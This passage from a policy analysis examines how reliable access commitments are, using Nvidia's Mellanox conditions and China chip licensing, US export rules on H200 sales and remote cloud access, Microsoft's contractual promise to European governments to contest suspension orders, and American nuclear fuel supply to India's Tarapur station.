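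Nvidia replied that it complied with the law "in all respects". Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, put the possible fine at 1 to 10 per cent of the previous year's revenue. Nvidia's Chinese sales had been $17 billion, or 13 per cent of its total, so the fine could be $1.3 billion to $13 billion if SAMR counted worldwide revenue, or $170 million to $1.7 billion if it counted only Chinese sales. Even the largest fine would not make Nvidia defy Washington, because an American company that ships chips without a licence risks prosecution and the loss of its right to export.

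SAMR may have cared more about the effect in Washington than about Nvidia's conduct. Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) reported that the announcement came as a surprise during tariff talks between American and Chinese officials in Madrid. In November the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce. Ending Nvidia's investigation would remove the threat of a fine, but the duty to supply would remain, and SAMR could investigate again if relations worsened.

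Two of the seven Mellanox conditions were confidential. Their content began to emerge in December 2026, when Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified to two House committees. Nvidia had agreed not to move key Mellanox technology to the United States, according to *Nvidia Agreed to 'Non Public' Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (Associated Press, 2026). Teter said the Chinese did not want Nvidia to "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" that customers in China could no longer obtain. *Nvidia's secret deal with China* (Primack, 2026) adds that Nvidia promised to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel. Akin Gump's earlier analysis of the decision had raised a similar possibility, that the redacted text required Nvidia to keep some research and development separate.

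China apparently wanted to protect its supply from American law by controlling where the technology was developed. This works only in part, because the EAR can reach products made abroad if they depend on American technology. US bans also cover complete Nvidia servers, including the Mellanox networking inside them, as heise online pointed out. Teter said the condition made no difference to export controls, though he admitted he did not understand why China had wanted it.

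The public conditions may have helped China more. CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* reported that Chinese state-controlled companies had combined Nvidia's weaker, permitted chips with Mellanox equipment to speed up their AI projects. CBS described this as circumventing the controls, but sales that needed no licence were legal. The complaint is really that the rules had a gap and that Nvidia had promised China it would continue the sales the gap allowed.

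Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objected to the word "secret" and preferred "non-public agreement". He is partly right, because Caixin had reported in April 2020 that two conditions were confidential. But American officials could not weigh the risk of terms they had not read. As Schelling argued, publicity usually makes a promise more credible, but this promise probably lasted longer because the US government did not know about it.

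### The H20 and the 15 per cent arrangement

Nvidia designed the H20 for China. The chip stayed below the performance limits that BIS had set in October 2023, so Nvidia could sell it there without a licence. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would now need a licence, and that the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers.

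Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use, and missed about $2.5 billion of sales in the same quarter. A chip made for one market has few buyers elsewhere, and Nvidia later sold only about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of Nvidia's August 2025 earnings call. The H20 was the kind of specialised investment that Williamson thought needed protecting. Nvidia had made it relying on a technical threshold that BIS had never promised to keep, and the US government paid nothing when it changed its mind.

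Three months later the US government changed its mind again. Nvidia announced in July that US officials had assured it they would grant H20 licences, as Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair* reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), protested in a letter to Lutnick that the H20 was far better than anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, especially in memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, matters greatly for running trained AI models.

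According to VectorShift's summary of the August call, US officials said they expected to receive 15 per cent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but had published no regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia therefore had licences but only an oral understanding of what it owed for using them. It thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if the political problems eased.

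Conditions for Nvidia's sales to China did not ease, this time because of Beijing. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter.

### What an exporter must show under the January 2026 rule

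In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to "approved customers" in China if the United States received 25 per cent of the profits, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. BIS implemented the announcement through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January and replaced the presumption of denial on applications for such sales with case-by-case review.

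Any exporter can use the procedure if the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, but its B200 does not. The exporter must ship from the United States to a user in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere, so ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would have a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

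The exporter must also show that its Chinese sales will not reduce supply to American customers. It reports how many units it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States, and certifies that the sales will not divert factory capacity from American users' orders for similar or better chips. For each product, the total computing power it exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American users between the product's launch and the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, for example, it could export up to 500,000. Because the cap depends on American purchases of that chip, it will almost stop growing when American buyers move to newer models.

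Even when an exporter has a license for a Chinese order, it cannot fill that order if doing so would delay any existing or new order from an American user for its advanced chips. A Chinese company could therefore sign a contract, wait months, and still lose its place to an American company that ordered last week. This condition is very hard to reconcile with Nvidia's promise to SAMR to supply China on non-discriminatory terms.

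Each shipment must then pass a check by an independent laboratory, which can test a sample of its own choosing, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the sale. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason", and can do so by letter. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose access to the case-by-case procedure until they name another.

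The remaining conditions are security assurances that the exporter must collect from the buyer. They cover both the building and remote access:

- The buyer describes its physical security and its KYC procedures, which must keep out military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and companies on US blacklists.
- The exporter gives BIS a list of the remote users the buyer expects from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries, including companies with a parent there.
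- A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to a user it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model elsewhere.

These assurances are detailed, but BIS will find them hard to check. Its officials cannot freely inspect data centres in China, so they depend largely on documents that Chinese companies give to Nvidia. Nvidia bears much of the risk, because a false statement can void its licence. Beijing is probably unhappy that its cloud companies must name their customers to an American agency.

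An exporter that satisfies every condition is entitled only to a review, and BIS could still refuse the licence without breaking a commitment. BIS gave no target quantity, no presumption of approval and no assurance about later licences, whereas under the AI Diffusion Rule it had promised most countries a presumption of approval up to a published cap. Much therefore depends on the officials in charge. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. A later head of BIS could press staff to slow them down.

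### Does a share of the revenue make permission harder to withdraw?

A government that blocks an export normally loses no money. If it takes a share of each sale, it gives up revenue by stopping the sales. This raises *F*, the financial cost of withdrawal, for the party with the power to withdraw. The share might also lead some officials to support continued sales, because those who budget for the money will dislike losing it. On this view, Nvidia's payment makes its licence slightly more secure.

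The sums have been too small to test the idea properly. The table applies the agreed rates to Nvidia's forecast and actual sales.

| Licensed sales to China | Rate | Government's share |
|---|---|---|
| H20, Nvidia's forecast for August–October 2025: $2–5 billion | 15% | $300–750 million |
| H20, actual sales in that quarter: about $50 million | 15% | At most $7.5 million |
| Hopper chips (the family that includes the H200), August–October 2026: $2.4 billion | 25% | About $600 million |

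The US government collects $600 million in about an hour. No president who believed that the chips were strengthening China's army would keep allowing their sale for that amount. The argument is more serious at larger volumes. Nvidia estimated in August 2025 that the Chinese data-centre market could be worth $50 billion a year to it if it could sell competitive products there. A quarter of that would be $12.5 billion, which the government would notice losing, though it would still be a small fraction of the budget.

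The legal basis is also doubtful. The US Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Both objections applied to the 15 per cent arrangement, which may explain why the government never issued a regulation for it. For the H200 the government used a tariff. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips travel through the United States so that the government can collect 25 per cent there. An import tariff is easier to defend in court, but an opponent could argue that a charge on goods that enter the country only to leave again is in effect an export tax. Nvidia has little reason to bring that case while it wants the licences. If someone else brought it and won, the government would lose the revenue and might become less willing to permit the sales.

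Critics worry more about precedent. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the H200 decision should not be treated as a routine commercial matter. If a payment can outweigh a security objection, other buyers may reasonably conclude that the objection was never very strong, and the United States will have more trouble persuading allies to keep their chip technology from China. The precedent is bad for the buyer too. The US government's rate rose from 15 to 25 per cent in four months, although the higher rate was for a better chip, and nothing prevents it from rising again. Nvidia and its customers also got no promise in return for paying, such as a minimum term or a refund if BIS revoked a licence.

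The share is therefore a weak safeguard, and China's control of rare earths is probably a much stronger one. If Washington withdrew the H200 permission, Beijing could restrict magnet exports again and halt American production lines within weeks. That threat also makes the permission useful in trade talks, which gives the United States a reason to keep it revocable.

### Beijing's import permits and the halt in November 2026

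Chinese officials did not rush to use the permission. Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, advised companies in January 2026 to be cautious about ordering H200s and questioned Washington's motives, as The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported. His caution is understandable, because Chinese companies that relied on the H20 had lost access to it overnight, and orders for American chips take sales from Chinese chipmakers.

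Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that BIS had licensed a broader group of buyers by July. But Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

Beijing relaxed its block in August but still required import licences, granted case by case. ByteDance and Tencent, another large internet company, received the first deliveries. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity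 to run them. Chinese buyers therefore needed approval from both governments for the same chips.

Sales then rose to the $2.4 billion shown in the table, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, but stopped almost at once. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, told analysts that the company's forecast included no more licensed Hopper sales to China. The forecast alone would be weak evidence that sales had stopped, because Nvidia had also left Chinese data-centre chips out of its August forecast and then sold them anyway. But Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that shipments had ended.

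Nvidia gave up the permission although the US government had not revoked it. It did so a day after BIS published its rule on remote access, while Congress was investigating the company's links to China. Nvidia had little to lose, because it had plenty of other customers and, according to Technopolis News, China had been refusing most H200 deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributed those refusals to Beijing's wish to create demand for Chinese chips.

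Huang, who had long argued for selling to China, returned as chief executive on 23 November and could try to revive the sales, but he would face more opposition than before. Leaders of two House committees want new export-control legislation before the end of the year, and Vice President JD Vance has encouraged Congress to strengthen the controls. A statutory ban would bind BIS as well as Nvidia, and Nvidia could not avoid it by offering a share of the revenue.

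The halt also changes Nvidia's position under the Mellanox conditions. While BIS refused licences, Nvidia could answer any complaint from SAMR by pointing to American law. Nvidia has now stopped selling chips that BIS was willing to license, which is harder to defend if the duty to supply still applies. SAMR's case would still be awkward, because the Chinese government had been rejecting the chips.

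## Cloud services: Microsoft's contracts with European governments and US rules on remote access

When Nvidia stopped selling to its Chinese customers, they kept the chips they already had. A cloud customer instead rents time on machines in the provider's building, through an account that the provider can disable within minutes. If that happens, the customer loses its computing power and any files, software and AI models stored there that it has not copied elsewhere. Revoking a chip licence takes effect more slowly because it stops only future deliveries.

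This worries European governments, many of which run their email, records and public services on American clouds. In 2025 Microsoft began promising them by contract that it would fight any order to cut them off, but it cannot guarantee that it would win. A government can also make large changes to the rules by itself, as BIS did in November 2026 when it began requiring licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

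### The Digital Resilience Commitment

Microsoft announced its European Digital Resilience Commitment in April 2025, during a tariff dispute between the United States and the EU. The company promised that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure using all legal avenues available", including litigation. It also promised to include this commitment in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, making it binding on Microsoft Corporation and all its subsidiaries.

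Microsoft put the wording into its contracts in September 2025, when it added a clause headed "Challenges to Order or Binding Legal Obligation Suspending Online Services" to its Data Protection Addendum, part of the standard terms of its cloud contracts. The heading is broader than the April announcement because an order is addressed to someone, whereas a "binding legal obligation" could include a general sanctions law under which Microsoft has to work out for itself whom it may serve. The company also extended the clause, without customers having to ask for it, to regional governments and to public customers in Britain, Norway, Switzerland, the countries applying to join the EU, and a few others.

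Microsoft backed the clause with changes to how it runs its European business. Since 26 June 2025, a board made up only of European nationals has overseen its European data centres. Microsoft places this board at an Irish subsidiary that owns all its data-centre companies in Europe. This structure could matter in court because most American sanctions bind US companies and their foreign branches but not separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries, so the Irish company might be free to serve a customer that its parent could not. But the parent's American staff could not help it do so, and the Irish company would struggle without their software updates. The parent can also normally replace the directors of a company it owns.

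Microsoft said it would name European partners that could keep services running if a court required it to stop providing them. It would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use them.

A year later, two Microsoft executives, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, reported in *One year on* that the company's government contracts included the commitment and that the board was operating. Microsoft had also launched a "resiliency partnership" with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP. They did not mention the code in Switzerland, any findings from the independent auditor Microsoft had promised to engage, or a trial in which a partner took over a live service. Governments can check that the clause and the board exist, but they have much less evidence that the fallback would work.

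### What happens if Microsoft loses

The clause obliges Microsoft to challenge an order in court but not to disobey one, and the company would almost certainly comply if the courts upheld the order.

Microsoft might have to comply with a US order well before a court rules on its challenge, because a government order usually applies in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. Wilfully breaking US sanctions can carry up to 20 years in prison, so few managers would keep a service running in the hope of winning later. Judges can act fairly quickly, but their help might still come too late. When two American human-rights advocates challenged US sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court in April 2025, they waited about three months for a judge to block enforcement against them, and a finance ministry could not go that long without email.

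Litigation still has some value, because a lawsuit by one of America's largest companies would attract attention and might make officials hesitate to issue the order. Microsoft has also sued its own government before, including four times during the Obama administration. But its best-known case shows that even a victory may not last. From 2013 it resisted a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland, and it won on appeal in 2016. In 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed a law that settled the question in the government's favour.

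If Microsoft lost, its customers would depend on the partners. According to the company's 2025 overview, public-sector and highly regulated customers could move to a European-operated service if a non-European government legally restricted Microsoft and it stopped serving them. Moving a ministry's systems usually takes months, and the customer would need recent copies of its data. The partners could probably take in only the most important services at first, because Microsoft has more than 200 data centres in Europe and Delos was designed for the German public sector.

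The code stored in Switzerland would help the partners' engineers maintain the system, but the partners would also need trained staff, spare hardware and a steady supply of security fixes. American export rules can also apply to American software abroad, so an administration determined to cut off a European government could try to forbid the partners to use the code. The partners would then have to decide whether to defy the ban.

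### Who can hold Microsoft to the clause

The clause protects the public customers on Microsoft's list. A private bank or an AI start-up cannot invoke it, even if its service runs in the same building as a ministry's.

Some critics doubt that anyone will invoke the clause. Cleura, a Swedish cloud provider that competes with Microsoft, asked in *Analysis of Microsoft's new "European digital commitments"* whether a customer would sue in a foreign jurisdiction against the company that drafted the agreement. A national government is better placed to sue than most customers, but it would have trouble showing what it had lost. If Microsoft fights an order and loses, it has kept its promise, so the government has no claim. If Microsoft never goes to court, the government must prove that a lawsuit would have saved the service. The government might benefit more from a European court order requiring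 Microsoft's Irish subsidiary to keep the service running, much as a court in 1982 ordered a company to deliver goods despite an American embargo.

In the February 2025 version of the addendum, Microsoft (2025) promised that the terms in force when a customer bought or renewed a subscription would not change until the subscription ended. On those terms, Microsoft could not withdraw the new clause during a subscription, but it could drop it at renewal. A government that wants longer protection should negotiate for it before moving its systems, while it can still choose another provider.

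Microsoft has a strong commercial reason to keep the clause. It spends tens of billions of dollars a year on European data centres, which, as its announcement put it, "aren't on wheels". The data centres would lose much of their value if European customers left, which makes Microsoft's promise to fight more believable.

### The prosecutor's email and Nayara Energy

Two episodes in 2025 tested how Microsoft responds when sanctions affect a customer. The clause Microsoft introduced that September would not have covered either customer.

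In February the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The Associated Press reported in May, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

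Both versions can be true, because Khan could lose an account while the court kept its contract. They leave open who made the decision and whether the court had any real choice. Microsoft later told the *New York Times* that it had changed its policies and had not suspended the accounts of four ICC judges whom the United States sanctioned in June. That is a good sign, though the company could change them again. In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state.

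The other customer was Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds about 49 per cent. The EU put Nayara under sanctions on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended its email and other services. Nayara said that it had paid for its licences in full, that it could no longer reach its own data, and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It petitioned the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the service within about two days. Microsoft said little publicly except that it was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

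Nayara's case shows that the danger can also come from outside Washington, and that a provider may cut off a customer without a specific order because it reads a sanctions law cautiously and would rather anger the customer than risk prosecution. A promise to contest orders does little in that situation. Nayara needed Microsoft to promise to keep serving it until a court or regulator clearly required otherwise. The wider heading of the September clause may partly provide this for European governments, but it does nothing for an Indian company.

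### Why the clause does not cover demands for data

A government can also order a provider to hand over a customer's data while the service keeps running. The suspension clause does not cover this, but Microsoft makes a separate promise, Defending Your Data. It promises to challenge any government's demand for the data of public-sector or business customers in the EU where it has a legal basis to do so, and to pay compensation if it discloses data in breach of EU privacy law. Its announcements include no comparable promise of payment for a suspended service.

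The CLOUD Act of 2018, which ended the Irish email case, requires American providers to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. Microsoft emphasises that the Act also protects its right to object when a demand conflicts with EU law. But the Act's special procedure for objecting is available only where the other country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as Britain does. In other cases the provider has to rely on judges' general willingness to consider foreign law. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Microsoft France's legal director to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He could not, though he said no such transfer had ever happened.

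Customers may also be unable to tell whether Microsoft has kept this promise. A ministry would notice within minutes if its email stopped, but an American court can attach a secrecy order to a demand for data, and Microsoft has acknowledged that it may then neither confirm nor deny that the demand exists. If the customer alone holds the encryption keys, the provider can hand over only data it cannot read. Encryption therefore protects against these demands better than a contract does, though it does not help against a suspension of service.

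### Amazon's design and other ways to run a separate cloud

Microsoft's main cloud remains a single worldwide system with some European safeguards, while Amazon has built a second system, the AWS European Sovereign Cloud. It opened in January 2026 in the German state of Brandenburg, and Amazon plans to spend €7.8 billion on it by 2040. It has its own accounts, billing and login system, and staff who live in the EU operate it through German companies. Amazon designed it to keep running if it lost its connection to the rest of the world, and some of the European staff can use a copy of the source code in an emergency.

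Such a system would be easier to keep running than one that had to be moved to a partner after Microsoft had stopped service. But Amazon owns the German companies, so their managers would have to choose between German law and Amazon's instructions. Amazon's data there could still fall under the CLOUD Act.

Microsoft sells alternatives in which a European company, or the customer itself, runs the system. Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's software from data centres with local staff, as does Delos in Germany. A customer can also install the software on its own servers and disconnect them from the internet. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel add that the customer can run AI models on these servers.

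| Service | Owner of the operating company | Likely effect of a US order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ordinary cloud, with the clause | Microsoft | Microsoft litigates; if it loses, some customers can move to a partner |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | European staff could keep it running, if Amazon's ownership did not prevent them |
| Bleu and Delos | French and German companies | Local staff keep running the existing system without new updates |
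| Microsoft software on disconnected servers | The customer | The installed system keeps working without new updates |

This independence has drawbacks for customers. Bleu and Delos accept only public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and an organisation that runs its own servers loses much of the flexibility of cloud computing. All four depend on American companies for new software and for most of the chips they would need to run larger AI models. A French operator with French staff therefore still needs BIS to keep permitting exports to France, and since November 2026 it has also had to be careful about which customers it serves.

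### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For many years BIS mostly did not regulate cloud services. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed this position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally rent them in Malaysia or Japan.

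The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this freedom indirectly. An exporter needs a licence for the chips if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP for companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS still does not license the rental itself. In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. BIS will decide applications case by case.

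Linked data centres count together towards the threshold, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes them as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting a Chinese customer 200 B200s in each of five connected cities. It might avoid the rule by keeping the sites genuinely separate, which the firm advises operators to consider. The rule also sets no minimum share of American content, so it covers a server assembled in Taiwan or Germany if the server contains a covered American chip.

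Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed countries. For a data centre, this know-your-customer duty can be hard to carry out when a customer rents through a reseller or an investment fund.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social media app shows its users, is also difficult to apply. ByteDance can rent a large cluster to recommend videos on TikTok, but the same chips could train a language model. To rely on the exemption, an operator has to know roughly what its customer is doing. The strongest cloud privacy products, including Microsoft's, prevent the operator from seeing what runs on its machines. An operator that offers them may have only the customer's word that it is running a recommender system.

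According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials at the National Security Council and the Treasury wrote the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. A cloud company relying on informal assurances from BIS officials would therefore have learned little about the coming rule.

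### What happens to existing cloud contracts

BIS did not cancel any contracts. An operator that was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". BIS can take up to 90 days to decide on an application, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer until the deadline. The rule is already in force, although the public may comment on it until 19 January.

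Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt has rented 1,000 B200s to a Chinese company for three years. At about 36,000 TPP each, the chips total 36 million TPP, three times the threshold. The operator can apply for a licence, cut the rental to about 330 chips, or end the contract. If it ends the contract, the customer's right to a refund or damages depends on whether the contract excuses the operator for acting to comply with export controls.

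If the operator in this example owns its chips, the US government cannot suddenly shut them down. But BIS controls how the operator uses those chips by threatening to withhold the next generation, so ownership no longer leaves the operator free to choose its customers.

An operator that switches installed chips to Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day grace period for goods already in transit when the rule took effect. It also considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments for Chinese customers "contestable", so operators may face arguments about past contracts as well as future ones.

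Months earlier, in its May 2026 guidance, BIS had reassured these operators that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026) noted that the guidance also covered storage and disposal. An operator that relied on it to sign a three-year contract with a Chinese customer in June had less than six months before the rules changed.

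Suppliers have been stricter than BIS. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises a CNBC report that some sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply specialist AI cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. The rule allows such rentals below the threshold, and above it with a licence. Nvidia had refused only customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms. Like Microsoft with Nayara, the sellers apparently gave up lawful business to avoid a legal risk.

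Within a week of the rule taking effect, thousands of Nvidia B300s were up for resale, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. The price of renting a B300 had fallen by about 7 per cent in a month, so customers elsewhere may get cheaper computing for a while. China threatened countermeasures. Cloud companies that do business in both China and the United States could then, like Nvidia, risk being punished by one government for doing what the other requires.

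### What a provider can guarantee

A cloud provider can guarantee its own conduct by promising to go to court, to give as much notice as the law allows, to keep a customer's data in a form that another company can use, and to pay if it suspends a service when the law doesn't require it to. Microsoft has promised European governments that it will go to court, and it lets customers copy their data out at any time. Its published commitments don't include a minimum notice period or payment for suspension. Either would help in a case like Nayara's, because a provider that had to pay for an unnecessary suspension would read a sanctions law less cautiously.

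Only the US government can promise that no order will come, and it has made no such promise to Europe. It could, for example, exempt cloud services for European public bodies from future sanctions. The Treasury already permits some internet and cloud services for ordinary Iranians despite the sanctions on Iran. The Treasury can withdraw such permissions, but a published exemption would at least let providers keep serving their customers without guessing what the law requires. A provider can promise a Chinese company renting above the threshold only that it will apply for a licence.

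An EU law called the blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, and the EU could extend it to sanctions that threaten cloud services. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary would then have a legal reason to keep operating, though its parent might face penalties in the United States for allowing this. A government that cannot tolerate any interruption would do better to keep its most important systems, with current data, on servers that its own staff can run, and to practise switching to them.

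## Nuclear fuel: US supply promises to India

Access commitments for chips and cloud computing are only a few years old, so nobody knows how they will hold up over decades. An older American promise, to supply India with nuclear fuel, has a longer record. In 1963 the United States made a binding executive agreement, one of the stronger legal forms ranked earlier, to supply fuel for 30 years to a nuclear power station at Tarapur, near Bombay. By 1981 it was telling India not to expect any more fuel, because Congress had passed a new law.

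### What the 1963 agreement promised

The station's two American reactors ran on enriched uranium, which has an increased share of the isotope U-235. India could not make this fuel, and the United States dominated the export market. The agreement, printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), was the first under a new American policy of assuring foreign reactor operators of long-term fuel supplies. Under its terms, the United States "will sell" and India "will purchase" all the enriched uranium that Tarapur needs, up to 14,500 kilograms of U-235.

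Under the agreement, the United States would permit exports of equipment "subject to applicable laws, regulations and license requirements", but the fuel clause contained no such words. It left the detailed terms and delivery schedules to a contract, which the two governments signed in 1966 after a delay caused by a war between India and Pakistan.

In return, India accepted safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check whether nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. It promised to use the fuel only for peaceful purposes and not to reprocess it (extract the plutonium that forms in a reactor) unless both governments agreed that safeguards would work. India also agreed to run Tarapur only on American fuel and to hold no more fuel than the station needed for efficient, continuous operation. The last two terms made it hard for India to protect itself against an interruption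 in supply, because it could not use a second supplier or build up a large reserve.

The United States had few grounds for ending the agreement early. It could do so if India broke the safeguards and failed to correct the breach. Either side could also end the agreement if they could not agree on handing the inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In that case, the United States would have to give India enough notice to arrange another source of power, and pay for any fuel it took back. Once the IAEA took over the inspections in 1971, the United States could end the agreement early only if India failed to meet its obligations.

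### The 1974 test and the 1978 Act

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. The United States had told India in 1970 that American material must not be used in nuclear explosives, but no Tarapur fuel was used in the device. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher later testified that India had kept its obligations under the 1963 agreement (Senate Committees on Foreign Relations and Governmental Affairs, *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India*, 1980).

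Congress responded to the test with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Under the Act, a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status could receive American nuclear fuel only if it accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. India refused to accept these "full-scope" safeguards unless every other country did, including the nuclear powers. India had not agreed to such safeguards in 1963, so Congress had in effect added a new condition to fuel sales that the United States had already agreed to make.

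To allow time for negotiation, the Act applied the new condition only to licence applications filed after 10 September 1979, and to earlier ones if the first export "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, decided on each licence. If it could not find that an export met the legal criteria, it had to refer the application to the president, who could authorise the export on grounds of non-proliferation or national security. Both houses of Congress then had 60 days in session to vote to overturn the decision.

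A fuel shipment to India required this procedure almost immediately. In April 1978 the NRC split 2–2 on the export of 7,638 kilograms, and President Carter approved it. In his message to Congress, Carter acknowledged that the United States had "agreed to supply all of the fuel requirements" of the station (*Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, The American Presidency Project). The House voted 227 to 181 against blocking the export. The NRC approved another shipment itself in March 1979.

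### Carter, the regulator and Congress in 1980

The next two applications, from September 1978 and August 1979, each covered about a year's supply. India's agent had filed both before the deadline, but neither shipment had left by March 1980. The State Department argued that "would occur" referred to the date the exporter had reasonably planned for, and that India should not lose its fuel because American officials had been slow. Bickwit (1980), the NRC's general counsel, called this position "not defensible" in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act*. On the State Department's reading, an application for South Africa that had been pending since 1975 might escape the new condition no matter how late the uranium left.

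On 16 May 1980 all four commissioners present voted not to issue the licences. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky warned in a separate opinion, attached to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980), that if India did not have to meet the condition, other countries would quickly ask for exemptions too. The United States therefore could not fully protect both its reputation as a reliable supplier and its reputation for enforcing its own rules.

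Carter authorised both shipments on 19 June. He maintained that they fell within the grace period and that approving them would therefore set no precedent. He wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Carter (1980) explained in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* that he also wanted to keep India from claiming that the United States had broken the agreement and thereby freed India from its promise not to reprocess the fuel.

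That danger was real, because the United States had already delivered more than 200 tons of fuel, and the used portion contained over a ton of plutonium. India maintained that its own promises bound it only while the Americans kept supplying fuel. Gilinsky wrote that India held the fuel "hostage", and Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told senators that "blackmail" was not too strong a word. The fuel was also a hostage in the economic sense used earlier, because the United States stood to lose control over the plutonium if it stopped deliveries. This risk made the American promise more believable and probably helped India more than the legal text did, though the American negotiators of 1963 had not intended it.

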